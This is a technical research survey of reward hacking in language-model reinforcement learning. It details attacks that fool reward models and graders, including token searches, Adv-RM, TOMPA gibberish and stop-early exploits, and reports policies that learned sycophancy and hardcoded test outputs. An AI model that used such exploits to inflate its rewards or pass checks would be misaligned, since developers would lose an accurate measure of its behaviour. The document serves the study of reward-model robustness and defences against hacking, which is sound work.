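Outputs that score above $V$ become more likely, and outputs that score below it become less likely. If every output the policy is likely to write scores close to $V$, all the terms that carry much weight are close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1,

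$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,J\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs, $L$ is the output length, and $J$ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward $V$ doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish while the policy still scores badly.

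A small gradient would matter less if it grew quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues ruled this out in 2025 by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. They proved that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\theta(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

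where $C$ depends on the size of the increase, the KL weight, the output length and $J$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of training. The bound applies to the reward model's own score and also to true quality. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training only approximates.

The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy either. Accuracy depends only on how the model orders outputs, while variance depends on how far apart it scores them. A reward model that scored ten answers between 0.501 and 0.510, in the right order, would be perfectly accurate but almost useless for plain policy-gradient training because its scores would vary so little.

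To test this, Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by taking their gold judge, itself a reward model, and shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on this reward improved more slowly than policies trained on learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's output pairs correctly. Across all the rewards they tried, the correlation between starting variance and the rise in the training reward after one epoch was 0.98. With longer training, the learned reward models lost their advantage, and some runs showed signs of reward hacking.

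The same theorem also applies to hacking. Suppose a reward model scores one worthless output +1 and everything else −1, and the policy writes that output once in a billion attempts. The reward variance is then about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, which makes the minimum training time about 630 times what it would be with a variance of 1. A run of ordinary length would probably end with almost no hacks, even though the reward model scores a worthless output above every good one. This is an inference from the theorem, not a finding of the paper. Razin and colleagues used a reward of this shape in one of their proofs, but the high-scoring output was a good one, and they were studying how slowly a policy learns to produce it.

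If the reward gave the search nothing to follow, the measured reward would hardly rise during the run, unlike in a run with a sound reward. A low hacking rate is nearly uninformative when the reward barely moved, whereas a large rise shows that the search at least had something to follow.

The comparison with obfuscated gradients is imperfect, because a defense such as thermometer encoding removes the gradient for every image, while reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues proved that, under the same reward model, one starting policy can improve quickly and another arbitrarily slowly. They also trained several policies on four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most in training, but the gold score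 did not rise to match. A developer who sees little hacking with one policy therefore can't assume that the reward is safe with another.

Flat rewards also occur in practice. The 2023 paper examined seven text-generation datasets with two older models, GPT-2 and T5. In three datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance and a low average reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved the models' outputs on those prompts. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the incentive for varied output did not fix this. Adam, the usual optimizer, didn't fix it either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and a prompt with a flat reward still contributes very little to that gradient.

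A short phase of supervised training on good examples worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Someone looking for exploits could presumably start with supervised training on examples of suspected hacks, much as Clay and colleagues made their film quotation learnable by first fine-tuning a model on it.

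### Tied groups in GRPO

In GRPO, if every output in a group gets the same score, each one has an advantage of zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the gradient is then exactly zero, whatever the shared score, so eight answers that all score 1 produce the same update as eight that all score 0. If the run has a KL penalty, only that penalty still moves the policy.

With pass-or-fail rewards, ties are common. If an output passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ outputs is tied with probability

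$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) notes. For groups of eight, this is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.5, 92% when $p$ is 0.01 and 99.2% when $p$ is 0.001. Suppose a policy can't solve a problem honestly but has a 1% chance of writing something that fools the grader. Then about one group in 13 gives the policy any signal at all on that problem. The formula is symmetric, so updates become rare again once nearly every output passes.

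Nearly equal scores affect GRPO very differently from exactly equal ones. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a lone 0.501 among seven scores of 0.500 gets the same advantage as a lone 1 among seven zeros. *ExTra*'s result therefore covers only exact ties, and a nearly flat reward need not stall GRPO as it stalls plain policy-gradient training. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, and the variant DAPO skips tied groups to avoid wasting updates on them.

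Magnifying small reward differences can also do harm. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up a low-variance reward amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate. If the differences are random, the updates should roughly cancel over many groups. But if a reward model consistently scores some empty phrase 0.001 higher, GRPO may well learn to use that phrase, while an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would hardly respond to it. The same flaw could then affect one team's hacking rate and not another's because they used different algorithms.

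### Three tests of process reward models

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which might give a search more to follow than a single score would. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models for mathematics with increasingly strong searches. Two of them, Skywork models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, estimate at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, and the score of the last step is the reward. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first error, so its reward is the lowest score of any step.

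In the first test, which used no search, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o make fixed edits to existing solutions and measured how much the reward changed. Some edits, such as rephrasing, left the mathematics intact, so the reward should have stayed the same. Others broke the link between question and solution or added a false assumption, so the reward should have dropped. The table gives the average change for some of the edits.

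| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models ignored changes of style. Qwen's model penalized changed numbers and false assumptions much more heavily, so it looks like the better judge on most of these figures. The result for swapped questions is doubtful. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably catching the swap and Qwen as mostly missing it, but the paper's averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

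The second test was a gradient search. Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and looked for a single block of $k$ tokens that would raise the reward of all eight:

$$\max_{e}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q,\, \tau\oplus e) \;-\; \lambda\,\Omega(e)$$

Here $B$ is the set of flawed solutions $\tau$ with their questions $q$, $R$ is the reward, and $\tau\oplus e$ is the solution with the block $e$ added. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient from one to another. Instead, it treats each position in the block as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The term $\Omega$ measures how spread out these mixtures are. As the search raises $\lambda$ over 1,000 steps, each position settles on a single token. Tiwari and colleagues added the finished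 block to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used.

In the third test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the 2024 problems, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. They ran this test on two of the three reward models.

| Reward model | Token search, 2024 problems | Same tokens, 2025 problems | Reward under GRPO | Accuracy under GRPO |
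|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 | about 0.1 → over 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 | no run | no run |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

On Skywork-1.5B, the search found blocks of 100 tokens that tripled the reward of flawed solutions that the search had not used. The tokens were mostly mathematical connectors, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. With blocks of the same length, the reward rose much less on Skywork-7B, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute partly to the model's size.

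On the Qwen model, the search ended with a lower reward than the solutions had without any added tokens, and Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the model "resists optimization entirely". But the model had already given these eight flawed solutions an average reward of 0.658 before the search, which does not suggest strict scoring.

GRPO then broke it completely. Within 100 steps, the policy was producing only one output: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a judge that looks for errors gave it full marks. When every output in a group has the same score, the reward doesn't push the policy to write anything else.

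In the Skywork-1.5B run, by contrast, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, and its accuracy peaked at roughly one problem in 30. To find out what the reward model was responding to, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style.

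Nearly all the answers were still wrong, so the 57% that remained after rephrasing is not evidence of better reasoning. Rephrasing alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since it changed the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average in the first test.

The training problems were also far too hard for the policy. It produced almost no correct solutions to reinforce, so it could earn more reward only by exploiting the reward model. On easier problems, it could also have earned more reward by solving them correctly, which might have delayed the hacks.

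### Why the token search failed

The token search on the Qwen model failed as an attack, because an attacker could have left the flawed solutions unchanged and kept the score of 0.658. A search that does worse than no search resembles the warning signs of masked gradients. In an image attack, this result would be close to conclusive evidence of masking, because the original image is always within the budget. But this search had to add exactly 1, 50 or 100 tokens, so it could not keep the original solution, and perhaps every possible addition lowers the score.

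The results for shorter blocks still suggest that the search was weak. Adding a single token lowered the average reward from 0.658 to 0.355, and some other token in the vocabulary, perhaps just a space, would probably have lowered it less. Adding fifty tokens did no better than adding one.

Other measurements suggest the gradients were of some use. Tiwari and colleagues estimated the size of the high-reward region around the optimized tokens and around random ones. For blocks of 100 tokens on the Qwen model, the figures were 1.57 and 0.42, so the search had found something much better than random text. For a single token, both figures were 1.42. They report no search without gradients and no trial on a model with a planted exploit, either of which could have shown how weak the search was.

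Eight solutions is also a very small sample. The Qwen model gave the flawed 2024 solutions an average score of 0.658 and the flawed 2025 solutions 0.287, which shows how much the average depends on the choice of problems. Comparing the same eight solutions before and after the search avoids that difficulty. But if the scores of just two solutions each fell by about 0.9, that would account for the whole drop.

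The scoring rule may explain more than any of this. The reward is the lowest step score, so a flawed solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85 gets 0.20, and another step at the end can lower that but never raise it. For that reason Tiwari and colleagues placed the tokens for the Qwen model before the solution, where they could help only by changing how the model judged the faulty step. This is a simpler explanation of why adding text to a solution seldom helps than the one they suggest, which is that raising the score of one step pushes others down.

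Deleting text is much more effective. The reward model scores each step from the question and the text up to that point, so removing the last two steps leaves the scores of the first two steps unchanged and raises the reward to 0.90. The token search could not delete anything, but GRPO's policy wrote its own solutions and could stop before making a mistake.

GRPO probably also had an easy route to this exploit. Language models often begin a solution with a sentence much like the one the policy ended up repeating, so the policy only had to learn to stop early rather than discover an unlikely string. Each step it dropped removed one more chance of a low score, so progressively shorter solutions would have earned partial credit.

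Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, had already found a similar hack with their own process reward model. When they credited the policy with the sum of its step scores, it learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and training collapsed at step 25. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3. At step 270, however, the measured reward was climbing while correctness fell sharply, and the policy had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

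Cheng and colleagues attribute the hacking to how the reward model scores answers. It scores each step without the later steps as input, so the score for a harmless opening doesn't reflect whether that opening is the entire answer. All their experiments with process rewards alone ended in hacking. When they gave the policy true answers for a tenth of the training problems, the run remained stable. At step 200, the run with process rewards alone still showed a substantial improvement and little sign of the exploit.

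Weaknesses other than minimum scoring can also lead to such outputs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a 72-billion-parameter language model compared each complete response with a reference answer. The policy still collapsed to responses of fewer than 30 tokens, made up of openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:". Zhao and colleagues then submitted a fixed list of such phrases directly, with no further training, and this was enough to find the same weakness in other judges. On one set of questions, "Let's solve this problem step by step." passed as a correct answer 70.5% of the time with the original judge, 23.8% with GPT-4o and less than 5% with two other commercial models.

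The Qwen result therefore most likely arose because the two searches had different outputs available, although the token search may also have been weak. Cutting the flawed solutions off after their first sentence and scoring them again would be a direct check that needs no optimizer.

Neither method was stronger on every reward model. On Skywork-1.5B, the token search raised the reward of flawed solutions to 0.924 on the 2025 problems, while the GRPO policy's own solutions averaged 0.641. On the Qwen model, the token search found nothing useful and GRPO found an output with the maximum reward. A policy can rewrite the whole solution, whereas a token search must keep the one it started from. But a policy learns only from outputs it samples, and a token search can write strings that no policy would ever produce. A failure of one method is therefore weak evidence that the other would fail.

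It is therefore unclear how robust Skywork-7B is. Tiwari and colleagues credit it with partial robustness because the token search raised its reward only from 0.320 to 0.377 on the 2025 problems. But the Qwen model had done even better on that test, and nobody trained a policy against Skywork-7B to see whether it would fail as the Qwen model did.

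## Targeted search against learned reward models

The searches that Tiwari and colleagues ran on process reward models could reach different outputs, so it is hard to say why one succeeded where another failed. Bukharin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on reward models that score whole responses. They started from the same language model and trained some policies against a reward model in the usual way and others to find its mistakes.

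### Paying a policy to find mistakes

A policy can't earn a reward for finding mistakes unless something recognizes them automatically. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model for this. If the target model scores a response highly and the other model scores it very low, at least one of them is wrong. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

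Here $r_1$ is the target and $r_2$ is the other reward model, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12, and $C$ is a penalty large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The details of the reward matter a great deal. The table starts with four invented responses at $\lambda = 10$, $T = 0$ and $C = 25$, then shows the effect of changing one part of the reward at a time.

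| Response | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Adv-RM | With $\lambda = 1$ | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | −12.5 | 0.1 | −12.5 |
| Answer that both models like, the target more | 4 | 1 | −6 | 3 | −6 |
| Bad answer that fools the target | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Bad answer that the target rejects | −1 | −3 | −26 | −26 | 29 |

Only the full method rewards the policy most for a bad answer that the target model scores highly. If the two models are weighted equally, the policy gets more reward for an answer that both score highly. Removing the threshold instead favors answers so bad that both models give them low scores. In one of the paper's tests, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts by a strict standard. Equal weights lowered this to 16%, and removing the threshold lowered it to 0%. A team that made either mistake might have concluded that the reward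 model was close to unbreakable.

The second reward model is useful mainly because the search looks for extreme cases. Among the responses that Adv-RM found, disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score. Among the starting model's own responses, the correlation was −0.05, so measuring disagreement on ordinary outputs would have revealed very little about their quality.

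Adv-RM can also miss bad answers that both reward models overrate, because the policy gets no reward for finding them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Over-training and targeted search compared

In the paper's synthetic test, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They labeled comparisons with it, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the labels, and attacked one of these using another trained on the same data in a different order. The search did not use the gold judge.

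Ordinary training against the target gave the best gold score after 50 steps. Training then continued to 150 steps to produce a policy that had optimized too far. The experiments also included TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. People and two language models judged the results for three leading public reward models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. An attack succeeded if the target and the judge ranked two responses in opposite orders.

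| Target | Judge | TextFooler | Over-training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, test prompts | Gold reward model | 18.8 | 7.6 | 100 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | People | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 56 | 32 | 99 |
| | Llama 405B | 2 | 14 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | People | 13 | 24 | 83 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 7 | 71 |
| | Llama 405B | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | People | 18 | 18 | 79 |
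| | DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 23 | 76 |
| | Llama 405B | 2 | 19 | 82 |

The synthetic results are similar under the strict standard, which requires the target to score the response above average and the gold judge to score it almost two standard deviations below average. Over-training succeeded on 1.3% of test prompts, TextFooler on none and Adv-RM on all.

Most of the gap between Adv-RM and conventional policy training must come from their different objectives and the extra information from the second reward model, not from extra computation. Bukharin and colleagues report that an Adv-RM attack and a conventional policy training run each took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs. In the synthetic test, Adv-RM did get four attempts per prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement, but four attempts could have raised the over-trained policy's 7.6% to about 30% at most.

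The over-trained policy was a weak attack because it often still wrote good answers, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. Its low reward hacking rate was a fair description of the policy but underestimated how often the reward model could be fooled, by 92 percentage points in the synthetic test and by about 60 to 80 points in the human-judged tests.

The human figures come from four annotators who didn't know which method had produced each response. They judged only 50 samples per method, so the standard errors are as large as 6 points. Small differences are therefore unreliable, but the smallest gap between over-training and Adv-RM is 59 points.

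The choice of judge mattered almost as much as the choice of search. On Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM succeeded 83% of the time according to people, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. The same over-trained policy had a rate of 24%, 7% or 3%, depending on the judge. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses fool the judges too. DeepSeek-R1 also erred in the other direction, counting far more TextFooler successes than people did. A developer who relies on one model judge could report a low hacking rate because the search was weak, the judge missed successes, or both.

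Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded responses without punctuation. Missing punctuation is a milder fault than gibberish, so the success rates don't measure how harmful the exploits would be. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks on the two Nemotron models didn't transfer between them, so a reward model that resists exploits found on another model may still have many of its own.

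### High scores for gibberish

Adv-RM's policy writes more or less natural language, so it can't show how a reward model scores text that no language model would normally write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with an attack called TOMPA. A language model produces text as a sequence of numbered tokens. TOMPA replaces each number with another according to a fixed table and turns the new numbers back into text, so an ordinary sentence becomes a string of unrelated word fragments. It then gives this string to the reward model.

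The attacking policy doesn't need access to the table. GRPO raises the probability of the original tokens that led to a high score, and over many updates the policy learns which of its words turn into fragments that the reward model scores highly. The score is the only feedback, with no KL penalty. TOMPA doesn't need a second reward model because the scrambled text is almost certainly worthless, so a high score is nearly always a mistake. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy can't score well by writing a good answer.

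Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. One of their two tables shuffled the vocabulary at random. The other kept one model family's numbers but matched them to another family's vocabulary. They targeted two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

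| Responses | Mean score, Llama version | Scored above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen version | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| TOMPA, other family's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. With the Llama version, GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a response built from repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" scored 43.75. Zhang and colleagues support the description "gibberish" with examples like this rather than human ratings of all 800 responses, but the examples leave little doubt.

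Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to strange text in general. A tester who sampled random gibberish would have found no problem, and neither would one who stopped the attack after its first steps. Before training, the shuffled responses had an average score of −18.15, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5's answer.

A search can cover every possible reply if replies are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens (2025)* asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. This search could not miss a higher-scoring one-token reply. The Llama 3 vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token replies, so longer replies require an optimizer, which may miss the worst cases.

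Zhang and colleagues truncated responses from the attack that used the other family's vocabulary at different lengths and scored them with the Llama version of the reward model. The shortest pieces got negative scores. The mean was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's average, but above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens. The researchers conclude that the exploit depends on length. But truncating a response also removes its ending, and the policy was trained on responses of up to 2,048 tokens, so the last 256 tokens may contain something the reward model responds to. In either case, a test that scored only the first 1,792 tokens would have missed the exploit.

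The paper has no ordinary training run for comparison, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did one with the same Llama-based reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against it for 600 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty. The policy's accuracy on trivia questions and its expressed confidence stayed at their starting levels. They weren't looking for gibberish and measured only a few properties, but those figures show no sign that the reward model prefers nonsense to GPT-5's answers. The flaw can exist even if a normal run would never drift into such text.

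### Retraining on the attacks

Adv-RM's attacks can also serve as training data. Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response with an ordinary one that scored above average and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new reward model, add what they find and train again. No person checks the labels, which is reasonable only if the adversarial responses are nearly always worse.

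Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. In the synthetic test, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later decline. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, probably because the examples were too similar. The full procedure, with two rounds of attack, took three times as much computation as conventional training.

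After those two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Testing the reward model this way resembles the old mistake of testing a defense with the attack it was trained on, but the test was better than many of the early ones for images because each round trained a new attacking policy against the current reward model, so the attack could adapt to the repair. Adversarial training on images also held up against the attack used in training, but the better evidence for it was that other attacks gave nearly the same figure.

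The failure could also come from the search. If the repair pushes the known bad answers below the threshold, the policy receives the target's score minus a constant, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a different baseline. Nothing then directs the policy toward a new kind of bad answer that clears the threshold unless it happens to sample one. The failure may therefore mean that the repaired model is sound, or that the attack has become the weak search it was meant to replace.

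The longer training runs are a more independent test, since ordinary training doesn't use Adv-RM's objective. They show that the repair is useful, but they can't show that few exploits remain, because ordinary training didn't find most of the exploits in the original reward models.

### Other attacks on hardened reward models

No independent team appears to have attacked the repaired Adv-RM models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues didn't test them against standard attacks either. The closest substitute is Tamber and colleagues' own experiment, in which they hardened reward models against one attack and then tried others.

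The experiment used 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones. A search edited each rejected response until the reward model scored it above the good one, for up to 512 steps. At every step, the search scored 256 edited versions and kept the highest-scoring one. The edits were crude changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen with gradients (HotFlip), or word swaps proposed by another language model. The table gives the percentage of rejected responses that ended up ahead, with the average number of steps in parentheses. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

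| Training of the 3-billion-parameter reward model | Crude edits | HotFlip | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) |
| Against crude edits, strongest setting | 29.7 (408) | 70.0 (281) | 95.0 (106) |
| Against HotFlip, strongest setting | 30.3 (403) | 42.0 (382) | 89.7 (140) |
| Four methods combined, medium setting | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) |

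Training a reward model against crude edits cut the success rate of those edits from 93% to 30%. A developer who tested only with crude edits would have missed that language-model swaps still succeeded 95% of the time. The training did make the swaps take about twice as many steps, but that would barely hinder an attacker willing to run a longer search.

A small search can also overstate how much hardening helps, as Tamber and colleagues showed on a retriever, a model that scores how well a passage matches a query. With a small search, hardening appeared to cut the success rate of crude edits from 72% to 9%. With four times as many steps and more candidates per step, the same attack succeeded on 78% of passages for the hardened model and nearly 100% for the original.

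These success rates are uncertain because nobody judged the edited responses. Tamber and colleagues assume that a rejected response remains worse than the good one after any number of edits. This is a safe assumption for crude edits, which turn the text into nonsense. But language-model swaps produce readable text, and a hundred of them might turn a harmful answer into a harmless one that deserves a better score. The 95% figure is therefore probably too high, but it is unclear by how much.

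They also attacked the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model that TOMPA had fooled. The model was trained on 26 million comparisons but, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. The three attacks succeeded on 84% to 94% of responses. The 3-billion-parameter version was harder to attack than either the 1-billion or the 8-billion version, so neither size nor benchmark accuracy reliably predicted robustness.

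Hardening helped in ordinary reinforcement learning. Policies trained against 8-billion-parameter reward models with the combined hardening drifted less from their starting point than policies trained against the plain version. A language-model judge also slightly preferred their answers, which won 46% of comparisons and lost 43% under the weaker KL penalty. Hardening can therefore improve training even if the reward model remains easy to fool through direct search.

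Other proposed repairs come with weaker tests. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) build adversarial responses, bad answers that score well, one token at a time. At each step, they take the most likely next tokens from a model trained to prefer bad answers and choose the one with the highest combination of reward and probability. Retraining on these responses made reward models more robust on average, but the test used four prepared changes: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. *HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model's last layer instead of retraining the model. That layer multiplies an internal description of the response by a fixed vector, and HARVE removes the part of the vector that points along directions associated with known hacks. The paper introduces its own benchmark of reward hacking. Fixed tests like these can confirm that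 a repair handles known exploits, but they don't search for new ones.

### An auditor trained against a hacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a separate detector, the Auditor. It reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a high-scoring response is genuine. A policy called the Hacker trains against it with the reward

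$$r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

and a KL penalty. The logarithm is close to zero when the Auditor is satisfied and strongly negative when it suspects an exploit, so the Hacker has to find responses that fool both networks.

The Auditor learns from responses that human labelers preferred, as examples of genuine quality, and from selected Hacker responses, as exploits. A response is more likely to count as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer and if its activations differ from those of the rejected answer in an unusual direction. The Auditor also continues to train on exploits it once missed, so that it doesn't forget them.

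Afterwards, an ordinary policy trains on the reward $r \cdot A^\gamma$. In a test on 1,000 responses with high rewards, genuine responses had an average reward of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the reward alone couldn't separate them. The Auditor gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a genuine response with these averages would receive a reward of 0.72 and an exploit 0.04.

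The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Policy | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| With a reward model repaired by Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
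| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Adv-RM row reports a rare outside test of that method. The repair removed about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in code gaming, which left many exploits in place. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the blind spot in Adv-RM, since two reward models trained on similar data tend to share such biases. They had a reason to want a rival method to do worse, but their explanation fits how Adv-RM works.

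Their explanation of why the Auditor beat retraining is less convincing. They call a retrained reward model a "one-time fix" that a policy can eventually get around, and say the Auditor protects continuously. But they freeze the Auditor before the final training, so it is a one-time fix too. They argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did, which is probably true. For the same reason, the low rates in the last row are to be expected from a mild attack. A new Hacker trained against the frozen Auditor would be a harder test than the ordinary policies in the table. The original Hacker also had a KL penalty to keep it near plausible language, so the Auditor may never have seen anything like TOMPA's gibberish.

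In one test of the Hacker, targeted search added nothing. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Hacker on all three of their tasks, it was sycophantic 68.9% of the time and gamed 59.7% of the coding problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reached 72.4% and 61.3%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Hacker also had to avoid the Auditor. Still, these exploits were easy to reach. The starting model was already sycophantic more than a third of the time, so ordinary training only had to make that behavior more frequent. The gap between ordinary training and targeted search should be largest for exploits that the starting model rarely produces.

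### Shared flaws and displaced flaws

Some flaws in reward models come from the comparisons used to train them, so every reward model trained on the same comparisons may share the flaw. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created such a flaw by training a language model so that, on prompts containing "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by quality. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did.

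The reward model trained on these pairs preferred the version with "AI" 77% of the time when the two answers were otherwise similar. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. GPT-4.1 usually favored similar answers without the word. Existing methods for training more robust reward models either didn't solve the problem or made the answers worse.

Adv-RM would probably miss this flaw if its second reward model had been trained on the same pairs. Both models would give higher scores to responses containing the word "AI", so the policy would earn no extra reward for disagreement between them by using it. A second model trained on other data might expose the flaw.

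Repairing a reward can also lead the policy to a different flaw. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, training on the unmodified reward didn't change accuracy or confidence on trivia questions. When they added a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair had worked.

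Lamparth and colleagues prove that a repair to a reward model that works, one that moves the problem elsewhere and one that overcorrects can get identical scores on any fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The difference appears only in what a policy writes after training on the repaired reward. They also examined 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

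## Coding environments and automatic graders under stronger search

Gibberish that fools a learned reward model won't make a broken program pass its tests, but graders that run tests have other weaknesses. A coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) often works on the same computer as the tests. It may be able to read the answers, change the reported results, or write a program that handles only the cases in the tests.

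### An agent that attacks benchmarks

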